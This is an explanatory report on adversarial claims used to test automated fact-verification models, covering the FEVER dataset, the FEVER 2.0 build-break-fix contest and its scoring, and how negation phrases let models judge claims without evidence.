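# Adversarial claims against automated claim verification models

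## How claim verifiers work and what counts as an attack

Automated claim verification, often called fact verification or automated fact-checking, is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a factual claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. A claim verifier, or verifier, is the model that gives the verdict. Such models are in demand because there is now more online information than people can check by hand, as Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey of the field.

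Since about 2019, researchers have also tried to make these models fail by writing or automatically generating claims that a careful reader would judge correctly but the verifier gets wrong. These adversarial claims test security, because anyone trying to get a falsehood past an automatic check can choose its wording. They also help researchers understand a model, since its failures give clues to how it reached its correct verdicts.

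### One claim through the pipeline

*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, gives the example claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The claim is false, since Peter Yates directed the 1968 film and D'Antoni produced it. A classical system needs three steps to check the claim.

The system starts with a retriever, which searches a collection of documents for pages that might be relevant to the claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built a simple one for *FEVER*, the dataset that most attack studies use. Their retriever turns the claim and every Wikipedia page into counts of words and word pairs, gives rare words more weight, and returns the five pages closest to the claim. "Bullitt" is a rare word, so the film's page should be among them. The system then ranks the sentences on those pages in a similar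 way and keeps the top five. Ideally, one of them names Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer. The verifier compares this evidence with the claim and returns a verdict, which should be REFUTED.

Word overlap is a reasonable way to find the right page but a misleading basis for the verdict, because the false claim shares the film's title, the word "directed" and D'Antoni's surname with the sentence that refutes it.

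Researchers treat the final comparison as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral), given a premise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gathered 570,152 premise-hypothesis pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by showing photo captions to crowdworkers and asking for new sentences. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true, as neutral.

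In claim verification the evidence is the premise, the claim is the hypothesis, and the three relations become SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The tasks differ in that an NLI model is given its premise, whereas a verifier has to use whatever the retriever found. Training on one task also transfers poorly to the other. Thorne and colleagues took an NLI model trained on captions and tested it on FEVER claims with the correct evidence supplied. It got 38.54% right, where guessing gives about 33%. The same architecture reached between 80.82% and 88.00% after training on FEVER, depending on how they selected evidence for the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

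### The making of FEVER

FEVER contains 185,445 short claims produced by 50 annotators. Each claim began with a random sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator saw that sentence and short descriptions of the terms it linked to, then wrote claims that each stated a single fact.

Annotators then altered the claims in six ways, which the guidelines illustrate with "Barack Obama toured the UK". A paraphrase says that President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom, and a negation says that he has never been there. One substitution replaces the UK with something similar, France, and another replaces it with something dissimilar, a dinner. The last two edits make the claim more specific (a state visit to London) or more general (a visit to a country in the EU). In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than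 add "not", so the designers changed the interface to discourage this.

An edit does not fix the verdict, since a claim that somebody distorted can still be true. The labels came from a separate round, in which annotators knew the page behind a claim but not the sentence. They searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose among three verdicts:

- SUPPORTED, if the sentences they selected gave strong reason to believe the claim.
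- REFUTED, if those sentences gave stronger reason to believe it false.
- NOT ENOUGH INFO, if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it.

The verdicts are relative to Wikipedia, so the designers avoided "true" and "false". They also asked annotators to err on the side of caution. For example, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" gets NOT ENOUGH INFO even if a sentence calls her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

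Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 FEVER claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers checked 227 examples themselves and found only four wrong labels, although in other cases the evidence was incomplete. NOT ENOUGH INFO seems to be the least reliable label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that, after the first FEVER contest in 2018, volunteers rechecked 618 claims that at least one system had missed and found 87 marked NOT ENOUGH INFO for which Wikipedia did contain an answer. That sample leaned towards hard claims, so the rate is a poor estimate for the whole dataset. Still, a verifier marked wrong on a NOT ENOUGH INFO claim has sometimes found evidence that the annotator missed.

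### Right verdict, wrong evidence

Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict, regardless of the evidence the system returns. The FEVER score is stricter because a correct SUPPORTED or REFUTED verdict counts only if the system also returns at least one complete set of gold evidence. Gold evidence consists of the sentences that annotators marked as settling the claim. A correct NOT ENOUGH INFO verdict needs no evidence.

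Verifying the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the USA takes evidence from two Wikipedia pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank. A system that answers SUPPORTED but returns only the sentence about the riots has the right label but gets no credit towards its FEVER score, because its evidence is incomplete. About 12% of FEVER's claims draw evidence from more than one page.

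The gap between the two measures can be large. The original baseline reached 50.91% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 31.87%. For the winner of the 2018 contest the figures were 68.21% and 64.21%. Much of the baseline's trouble lay in the search: in 58% of the errors that Thorne and colleagues examined by hand, the system had found no correct evidence at all. (In 22% it had found evidence that the annotators had overlooked, so the FEVER score is a little harsh.)

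Retrieval is still the bottleneck. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four newer datasets and found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. This makes attack results harder to interpret, because a fall in FEVER score may mean that a verifier misjudged good evidence or that it received none.

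### Adversarial claims and their makers

An adversarial claim is written or altered so that a verifier mislabels it while its correct label stays clear to a human. Thorne and colleagues require such claims to be grammatical, correctly labelled and within the rules of the task. "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" meets these requirements. It is a label-preserving rewrite, false for the same reason as the original. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" also meets them if the attacker changes the label to SUPPORTED.

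Researchers disagree about whether misspelled claims count as valid attacks. Thorne and colleagues exclude them because FEVER's guidelines reject claims with typographical errors. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) includes them, with examples such as "Liknedin is based in russia", because real people mistype. Both choices are defensible. A verifier that misjudges a claim because of a typo has a weakness that matters in use, but the failure tells us little about how it weighs evidence.

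This report covers attacks that change only the claim. Liu and colleagues also survey attackers who plant fabricated articles for the retriever to find, or who make up claims and evidence together, but those are a separate subject. The restriction to claims is practical because anyone can reword a post, while far fewer people can alter the sources that a fact-checking system consults. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same restriction for systems that search the web and calls it a realistic "input-only" threat model.

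Within that limit, attackers may reword a claim from the dataset or write a new one from the evidence documents, for example by combining facts from several pages. A reworded claim keeps the original's label and gold evidence if its meaning hasn't changed. A new claim needs its own label and gold evidence, which are slow to produce by hand and prone to error when produced automatically.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the outputs. Many cases fall in between. Thorne and colleagues wrote rewriting rules from patterns in FEVER's training claims without consulting any model's predictions, while Mamta and Cocarascu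 assume no access and apply their edits to see which ones cause errors. White-box attacks are a better guide to the worst case, while attacks made without access are closer to what an ordinary propagandist could do.

Attacks also differ in which part of the system they mislead. Replacing "Harvard University" with "university" removes the retriever's best search term. Inserting a negation may leave retrieval unchanged and instead mislead the verdict step. Experimenters can separate the two effects by giving the verifier gold evidence, which rules out retrieval errors.

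The direction of the error also matters. An attack may make a false claim pass as SUPPORTED or make a true one fail. Someone spreading a falsehood may only need to move the verdict from REFUTED to NOT ENOUGH INFO to avoid a warning label.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which leaves out claims that the verifier had wrong from the start:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of claims right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{number of claims right before the attack}}$$

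Suppose a verifier labels 800 of 1,000 claims correctly. An attacker rewrites all 1,000, and the verifier now mislabels 200 of those 800. The attack success rate is 200/800, or 25%. If the rewriting also turns 40 of the 200 original errors into correct answers, the verifier labels 640 claims correctly after the attack, and its accuracy falls 16 points, from 80% to 64%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack would give 360 out of 1,000, or 36%.

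All three figures describe the same experiment, so it helps to check which one a paper reports. Mamta and Cocarascu, for instance, define the rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that successfully attack the model, which doesn't make the denominator clear. None of the three figures accounts for validity. If 50 of the 200 successful rewrites changed the claim's meaning, the verifier may have been right to change its verdict on those, and only 150 successes were fair.

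### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is one explanation for why a model that does well on ordinary test claims can fail when a claim is reworded. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when test conditions get harder. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes are moved, because it learned their positions instead of their shapes. The paper also cites a language example, in which BERT could beat chance at picking the correct line of argument just from the presence of "not".

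Ordinary testing cannot expose this, since the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same coincidences. A particular pattern of errors would expose it. If claims containing "not" are mostly REFUTED in the training data, a verifier relying on that cue would do well on held-out claims by the same annotators and badly on negated claims that are true. Its mistakes would lean toward REFUTED, the label it would give the negated Bullitt claim. Adding "not" to false claims would also cause far more errors than equally large edits that didn't change the cue.

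Another sign is that a claim-only model, which sees no evidence, scores well above chance. Usmanova and colleagues found that on ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media, a fine-tuned claim-only model reached 61.8% accuracy and beat both the large language models and two leading fact-checking systems that had evidence. They suspect exploitable correlations between the claims' wording and their labels, though poor retrieval also held back the systems that used evidence.

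A successful attack does not by itself prove that a verifier has learned shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues say only that changing a model's prediction without changing the input's meaning indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". If a verifier's errors on misspelled claims are spread across all three labels, the simpler explanation is that it no longer recognises the words.

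### Verifiers in 2026

Many newer systems have replaced the purpose-built verifier with a large language model and the fixed copy of Wikipedia with a web search. RealTiCheck, which Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) present in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, is an example. It queries the web for news relevant to a claim, uses language models for narrowly defined text tasks, and combines the pieces of evidence into a verdict that the evidence does or does not support the claim. On benchmark datasets it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. (F1 balances how many of the system's verdicts of one kind are right against how many such cases it catches; macro-F1 averages this over the verdicts, and 1 is perfect.)

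Arya and colleagues also hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims less than a day old. Where the fact-checkers were unanimous, RealTiCheck scored an F1 of 0.87 on supported claims. On the benchmarks, keeping only relevant documents from mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 19.1%.

Web search alone does not make a language model a good fact-checker. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Search brought only moderate gains, even though the answers were on the web. Supplying PolitiFact's own summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. Current models may search better than these 2025 models, but the result fits the older finding that getting the right evidence is most of the difficulty in verifying a claim.

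Some recent systems let the verifier control the search. Usmanova and colleagues describe one, FIRE, that searches for more evidence when the verifier's confidence is low. In such systems, misleading the retriever and misleading the verifier are harder to separate, because an attacker who changes only the claim can also change which evidence the system searches for and when it stops searching.

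## The FEVER 2.0 contest to build, break and fix verifiers

FEVER 2.0 was a 2019 contest in which some teams built verifiers, others wrote claims to break them, and anyone could then try to fix the weaknesses those claims exposed. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) is the organisers' account. The organisers read all the claims and marked teams down for faulty ones. This makes the contest a small but unusually fair test, because attackers who grade their own claims have reason to be lenient.

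### The three phases

In the first phase, builders trained systems on the original FEVER data and submitted them as software packages with a common interface. Three new systems qualified: DOMLIN, CUNLP and GPLSI. The organisers added the four best systems from the 2018 contest (UNC, UCLMR, Athene and Papelo) and the original FEVER baseline, bringing the total to eight.

In the second phase, breakers attacked those eight systems. A shared sandbox let each team submit 50 trial claims twice a day and returned every system's FEVER score. This was a black-box attack, but a team could try an idea, see which systems failed and write a better batch the same day. Teams also practised on the same systems that would decide their score, so the results are little evidence of how well the same claims would work on an unfamiliar verifier.

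Each breaker could then enter up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers labelled SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOT ENOUGH INFO. The organisers checked every claim for grammar, correct labelling and compliance with FEVER's guidelines. They gave half of the claims to the fixers to improve their systems in the third phase, and kept the other half as a blind test. The released half has 1,174 claims, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"*, and the blind half has 1,180.

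Three outside teams made valid entries: TMLab from Samsung's research institute in Poland, CUNLP from Columbia University and NbAuzDrLqg from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The organisers also entered a set of simple rule-based rewrites as a baseline. Only CUNLP and the organisers submitted close to the maximum number of claims, so 85% of the test claims are theirs, according to counts in the CUNLP team's paper, *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020).

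### Potency and the price of faulty claims

The organisers ranked breakers by potency, the average failure rate that a breaker's claims caused, scaled down by the share of those claims that were correct:

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(1 - f_{s,a}\right)$$

Here $f_{s,a}$ is the FEVER score of system $s$ on the claims of breaker $a$, and $S$ is the set of eight systems. The correctness rate $c_a$ is the share of the breaker's claims that passed the organisers' check. The FEVER score counts a correct verdict without the required evidence as a failure.

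| Breaker | Test claims | Correctness rate | Failure rate caused | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 84.81% | 78.80% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 81.44% | 68.51% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 64.71% | 79.66% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rules | 498 | 82.33% | 60.34% | 49.68% |
| Papelo (disqualified) | not given | 91.00% | 71.20% | 64.79% |

Dividing potency by the correctness rate gives the failure rate. For TMLab this is 66.83/84.81, or 78.8%, and for NbAuzDrLqg it is 51.54/64.71, or 79.6%. The two teams' claims were therefore about equally hard for the systems. NbAuzDrLqg finished 15 points behind because about a third of its claims were faulty. With TMLab's correctness rate, it would have scored 67.6% and won.

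The eight systems had an average FEVER score of 58.3% on ordinary FEVER claims, so a breaker who changed nothing would still have caused failures about 42% of the time. In an earlier experiment with six systems, Thorne and colleagues measured the potency of unmodified claims at 43.46%. The average failure rate is high partly because it includes the original FEVER baseline, which fails on nearly three in four ordinary claims. TMLab's potency of 66.83% is well above that of unmodified claims, but the organisers' rules, at 49.68%, are only a little higher.

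### TMLab's winning entry

Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019), in *TMLab*, describe a claim generator called the Generative Enhanced Model (GEM). It is a modified version of GPT-2, a language model that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. GPT-2 alone offers little control over the text it generates, so the team added a second input, a list of target words to include in the sentence.

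To train GEM, they took sentences from Wikipedia, used 20% to 60% of each sentence's words as the targets, and had the model write the sentence from those words and the preceding text. They sometimes added a few irrelevant words to the list so that the model would learn to leave some out.

To produce claims that no single sentence could verify or refute, the program then bases each GEM claim on two linked articles. It picks the first at random and the second from the links in the first article's opening five sentences. The context mixes sentences from both articles and ends with the first article's title, which becomes the opening of the claim. The target words come from the second article's second sentence.

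For example, the program paired the article on Remmina, software for controlling one computer from another, with the article on Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol. GEM generated a claim that Remmina is a client for Windows and "must run as a user on a Linux system". The Remmina article describes it as software for Linux and similar systems, so the claim mixes truth and falsehood, and separating them takes some effort. People are also unlikely to make such a claim.

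GEM doesn't label its claims, so two linguists labeled them independently. They agreed on only 58.5% of the samples, which is low for claims whose correct label should be clear to a careful reader. Of the final labels, 72.6% were REFUTED and just 4.3% were SUPPORTED. To meet the contest's balance rule, the team wrote 51 more claims by hand and entered them with 104 generated ones. The hand-written claims use tricks such as double negation, calculation and ambiguous words. One example is "There is a fashion house with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name".

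Niewiński and colleagues conclude that GEM's claims were the hardest in the contest, but the organisers' breakdown by attack type suggests that the hand-written claims were harder. On the 44 generated claims that passed the check, the average FEVER score was 38.07%, a failure rate of 62%. The organisers' simple rules caused failures 60% of the time, although that figure includes some faulty claims.

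The rest of TMLab's score must have come from its other claims. An overall failure rate of 78.80% on 79 claims means that the average system succeeded on 16.75 of them, which is also 38.07% of 44. If the published figures are consistent, no system got full credit for any of the other 35 claims, which must include most of the hand-written ones.

The same calculation shows that the failure rate also covers faulty claims. A 21.2% success rate on TMLab's 67 valid test claims alone would be 14.2 claims, fewer than the number of generated claims the systems got right. Thorne and Vlachos (2019) had planned to count only accepted claims when they announced the rules in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*. Under that rule, TMLab's failure rate would have been 75%.

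Nine of the valid TMLab claims were what the organisers call paraphrases. The team rewrote Wikipedia sentences using phrases from unrelated articles, so that the claims shared few words with their evidence. One claim was that finding a theory of everything, "considered a final theory", is still a challenge. The eight systems gave 72 verdicts on these claims, of which 31 (43%) had the correct label. None of the 31 came with a complete set of gold evidence, so the average FEVER score was 0.

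Thorne and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in finding evidence, which seems right but incomplete. The 43% should not be taken to mean that the verifiers understood the claims. TMLab wrote its manual claims to fill the SUPPORTED class, so a verifier that favoured SUPPORTED could label them correctly even if it had retrieved the wrong sentences. The zero may also be slightly too low if the annotators overlooked some evidence, and nine claims are too few to judge how well the method would work in general.

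A later survey by Liu and colleagues wrongly gives the zero FEVER score to GEM, which they call "Fact Mixing". In the organisers' table, the two zeros belong to TMLab's paraphrases and to SubsetNum, NbAuzDrLqg's template for comparing the sizes of regions. The survey's version suggests that a language model could automatically produce claims for which no system found the evidence, but people wrote TMLab's paraphrases.

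### Claims with nothing to search for

In *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, Kim and Allan observed that systems could usually find FEVER's evidence by searching for the words of the claim, so they wrote claims for which this search would fail.

Their "EntityLess" claims leave out the name that a retriever needs. "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents" is false, because Harvard has eight, but its only search terms are common words such as "university" and "alumni". A person would probably think of Harvard and look it up, but a system that matches words has no basis for choosing that page over thousands of others. The "EntityLinking" claims use a less familiar name. One claim is that the Kanha Tiger Reserve has many swamp deer, but the sentence about the reserve uses the name "barasingha". The system has to find a second sentence showing that these are the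 same species.

The team expected systems to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. That would be a mistake by the system as a whole, but not necessarily by the verifier, since NOT ENOUGH INFO is the right response to useless evidence.

The two retrieval attacks are clever, but the contest provides almost no evidence of how well they work. Of the team's 203 claims, only 10 were EntityLess and 9 were EntityLinking, while 100 came from the SubsetNum template. The blind test contained five claims of each retrieval type, and the annotators accepted two of the EntityLess claims and three of the EntityLinking claims. The organisers reported results only for attack types with more than five valid claims, so neither attack has a published score.

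The remaining evidence is a sandbox trial in which Kim and Allan tried the claim "More than 10 people have walked on the moon" on seven systems. Three gave the right verdict, but none found the right evidence. Liu and colleagues write that such attacks degrade retrieval, but they are describing a plausible design more than a measured effect.

The annotators rejected many of the team's other claims. The worst group was "NotClear", where they rejected 17 of the 20 claims in the test. These claims are about things that Wikipedia says are unknown. For example, the team claimed that in 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved the theorem named after him. Wikipedia says that he stated it that year but that "it is not clear whether he had a proof". The team labelled the claim NOT ENOUGH INFO, and the annotators disagreed.

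The annotators' decision is debatable, because FEVER reserves NOT ENOUGH INFO for claims that cannot be verified or refuted from Wikipedia, and this claim looks like one. Nine of the 17 were grammatical and failed only because of their label. If the annotators had accepted those nine, the team's correctness rate would have risen to about 74% and its potency to about 59%, enough to overtake CUNLP for second place.

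Other faults were plain mistakes. One example claim in Kim and Allan's paper is that Ireland has executed nobody since 1960. Their evidence, that the last execution took place in 1954, supports the claim, but the printed label is REFUTED. A verifier that correctly answered SUPPORTED would have been marked wrong.

The balance rule also affected the team's failure rate. Most of its attacks produced SUPPORTED or REFUTED claims, so it added 30 ordinary NOT ENOUGH INFO claims for balance. The organisers list 18 valid test claims of this kind, with an average FEVER score of 76%. Those 18 account for about two thirds of what the systems got right in the team's entry. The failure rate on the rest was around 92%, although that figure includes the faulty claims.

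### Papelo's disqualified entry

The organisers applied the same rule to another team, Papelo, and disqualified its breaker entry as unbalanced because it contained only NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. They still reported the entry's potency, 64.79%, which would have put it second. Its correctness rate of 91% was the highest of all.

The implied failure rate of 71% is easier to interpret than the others because NOT ENOUGH INFO claims need no evidence, so every failure is a wrong verdict. The average system classified about seven in ten of these claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia when, according to the label, they were neither. For a fact-checker, that is arguably worse than missing a page. The organisers don't describe how the team wrote these claims, and they excluded them from the builders' scores.

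### How the eight systems held up

The builders' score, resilience, is a system's average FEVER score over the breakers' claims, with more weight for breakers whose claims were more often correct:

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a \, f_{s,a}}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

$A$ is the set of four breakers that counted, including the organisers' baseline. For an average system, $f$ is one minus the failure rate in the table above, which gives

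$$\frac{0.848 \times 0.212 + 0.814 \times 0.315 + 0.647 \times 0.203 + 0.823 \times 0.397}{0.848 + 0.814 + 0.647 + 0.823} \approx 0.285$$

This matches the mean of the eight published scores, 28.5%.

The formula does not adjust for how many claims a breaker entered. TMLab and NbAuzDrLqg supplied 15% of the test claims but account for 48% of the weight. One more success on a TMLab claim raises a system's resilience by about 0.34 points, compared with 0.05 for a CUNLP claim. Thorne and Vlachos originally proposed pooling all the accepted claims, which would have given each claim the same weight. The final version prevents any breaker from dominating the scores by entering many claims, but it makes them depend heavily on a few dozen claims.

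| System | FEVER score, ordinary claims | Resilience | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% | 20.05 |
| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% | 26.69 |
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% | 32.64 |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% | 34.16 |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% | 33.74 |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% | 36.23 |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% | 38.44 |
| FEVER baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% | 16.39 |

Every system did much worse on the breakers' claims. Many of these claims needed more facts or harder reasoning than ordinary FEVER claims, so the drop does not measure the effect of wording alone. There is also no attack success rate, because a newly written claim has no original version that the verifier first judged correctly.

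Papelo had the highest resilience despite having the second-lowest FEVER score on ordinary claims. DOMLIN, which used the newer language model BERT and had the best ordinary score, finished third in resilience. Papelo led DOMLIN by only 1.49 points, equivalent to four to five TMLab claims, so the exact order means little. But Papelo's resilience still needs explaining, because it scored 11 points lower than DOMLIN on ordinary claims.

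Papelo's design may explain this. In *Team Papelo*, Malon (2019) describes a system that reads every sentence of several articles and judges them one at a time with a classifier built for high precision. If no single sentence clearly supports or refutes the claim, the system answers NOT ENOUGH INFO. Thorne and colleagues found that Papelo gave this answer to most of the rewritten claims in their earlier test, and it earned full credit whenever the answer was correct. In *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, Thorne (2022) repeated the test and concluded that Papelo scored higher "despite similar deficiencies in the system".

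Nobody has published Papelo's answers from the contest, but the sandbox trial fits this account. Kim and Allan tested five claims there, all SUPPORTED or REFUTED, and Papelo gave the wrong verdict on every one.

The balance rule rewards this strategy. A third of the claims were labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so a program that always gave that answer would have had a resilience of about 33%, placing it fourth, just ahead of CUNLP. Papelo, which had the highest resilience, would have beaten it by only four points. Papelo may therefore have scored highest without understanding the claims better, though the low resilience scores are still good evidence that the systems struggled.

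It can be sensible for a fact-checking system to decline to answer when its confidence is low, but resilience scores cannot distinguish this caution from a habit of declining.

### The only repair

CUNLP was the only team to enter the third phase. It had attacked the other systems with claims that required several facts or reasoning about dates, and it now added components to its own system to handle such claims. The system's resilience rose from 32.92% to 36.61%, second to Papelo's, and its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose from 67.08% to 68.80%.

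This result is encouraging but limited. CUNLP knew its own attacks better than anyone, and those attacks account for about a quarter of the score. Hidey and colleagues fairly point out that they had designed the claims to be hard for their own model, but they still produced both the attacks and the fix with the same weaknesses in mind. They also trained the repaired system only on the original FEVER claims, so its gain doesn't show whether training on adversarial claims works. No other team took part as a fixer, so it is impossible to tell how much another team could have gained from the released claims.

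CUNLP's repaired system gained 3.69 points on the breakers' claims and still failed more than 60% of the time. Kim and Allan make the repair look far more successful than it was. They write that CUNLP's FEVER score went from 32.92% to 68.80%, and they speculate that the attacks were easy to fix because they were so similar to one another. But 32.92% is the system's resilience before the repair, and 68.80% is its FEVER score on ordinary claims afterward.

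## Negation words and other give-away phrases

The claims in FEVER 2.0 were hard for many reasons at once, so it is difficult to trace the systems' failures to any one weakness. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) isolated the models' reliance on the wording of claims. They measured how accurately a model can judge a claim from its wording alone, then built a test on which wording alone is useless.

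### Verdicts without evidence

The team trained BERT on FEVER's claims with the evidence removed. Without evidence, the model should do no better than chance, which is 33.3% because the development set (labelled claims held back from training) has equal numbers of the three verdicts. BERT got 61.7% right. With evidence, NSMN, the leading verifier from the 2018 contest, got 69.7%, and the attention model from the original FEVER baseline got only 52.1%.

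The eight-point gap between BERT and NSMN understates how much evidence helps. NSMN's 69.7% is close to what the contest winner scored when it had to retrieve its own evidence, so poor retrieval probably explains many of NSMN's errors. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, supplied evidence directly to RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT. Its accuracy was 61.50% with the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence. When they left out the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, accuracy was 79.09% with the claim alone and 92.24% with the evidence, so the model got nearly four in five supported and refuted claims right without evidence.

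BERT may have judged some claims using facts it learned from Wikipedia rather than the claims' wording. For example, it may have learned that the playwright Trevor Griffiths was born on 4 April 1935. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only model, InferSent, twice. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from large amounts of text and 54.1% with random vectors, which contain no knowledge. It also could not have memorised facts about the same people during training, because Thorne and colleagues kept the Wikipedia pages behind the training claims separate from those behind the test claims. Most of InferSent's success must therefore come from wording. Knowledge may account for more of BERT's score, because BERT contains much more of it than a set of word vectors does.

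### Finding the give-away phrases

FEVER's annotators made many of their false claims by altering true sentences, and the easiest alteration is to negate them. To find the phrases this habit left behind, one could look for those with the highest share of REFUTED claims, written $p(l \mid w)$ for a label $l$ and a phrase $w$. But a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, would score a perfect 1. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes frequency into account:

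$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(w,l)$ is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with that label, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences. The logarithm compares the label's share among claims with the phrase to its share overall, so it is zero when the phrase carries no information about the label.

Suppose a small dataset contains 10,000 two-word phrases, 2,000 of them in REFUTED claims, so $p(l)$ is 0.2. The counts below are invented.

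| Phrase | Times in REFUTED claims | Times in all claims | $p(l \mid w)$ | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.0111 |
| banned forever | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0008 |
| in the | 40 | 200 | 0.2 | 0 |

Using natural logarithms, the LMI of "did not" is 80/10,000 × log(0.8/0.2) = 0.008 × 1.386, or about 0.011. "Banned forever" is the more reliable cue, but its LMI is about fourteen times lower because it is so rare. A model therefore gains much more from learning "did not".

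These are the ten strongest two-word phrases for REFUTED in FEVER's training data:

| Phrase | LMI (millionths) | Share REFUTED, training | Share REFUTED, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% | 82% |
| incapable (of) being | 511 | 89% | 96% |
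| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |
| not have | 352 | 78% | 92% |

Only about 20% of the training claims are REFUTED, so even the 50% for "to be" is well above the base rate. That phrase probably appears here because it is part of longer ones such as "yet to be". The same phrases predict the same label in the development set, usually more reliably.

Eight of the ten phrases are negative, but only three contain "not". Since the interface discouraged simply adding "not", annotators may have used "failed to" or "unable to" instead. If so, the precaution made the problem slightly worse, because those phrases are better cues than "did not".

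Some phrases also predict the SUPPORTED label. Schuster and colleagues found that 90% of the training claims containing "at least one", such as "There has been at least one windstorm in Stanley Park", were SUPPORTED. This is probably because claim writers were instructed to make some claims more general, and a vaguer version of a true claim is usually still true. The cues for NOT ENOUGH INFO are weaker. Only 40% of claims containing the strongest cue, "worked with", have that label.

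The listed phrases cannot explain all of BERT's claim-only score. The team estimates that the 1,000 strongest phrases for each label could give away 34.3% of the REFUTED claims in the development set, 32.8% of the SUPPORTED and 16.2% of the NOT ENOUGH INFO. A model that got all of those right and guessed the rest would reach about 52% accuracy. The other ten points of BERT's score must come from subtler patterns or from world knowledge.

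### The Symmetric test set

A fact-checker should change its verdict when the evidence changes. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won one. A model that rejects every claim containing "failed to" would reject this one regardless of the evidence, so it would have been wrong before the final and right afterwards.

Schuster and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second pair by hand, with the same label but the opposite facts. They then swapped the evidence between the two pairs, which reversed both labels. One of their examples concerns the basketball player Magic Johnson:

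| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict | Verdict based on "did not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | He played for them for 13 seasons (original) | REFUTED | REFUTED |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | He played only for the Giants (new) | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers (original) | He played only for the Giants (new) | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
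| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers (new) | He played for them for 13 seasons (original) | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED |

Each claim appears twice, with opposite correct verdicts. A model that is given only the claim must answer the same way both times, so whatever rule it uses, it gets one right and one wrong and cannot score above 50% on the four pairs.

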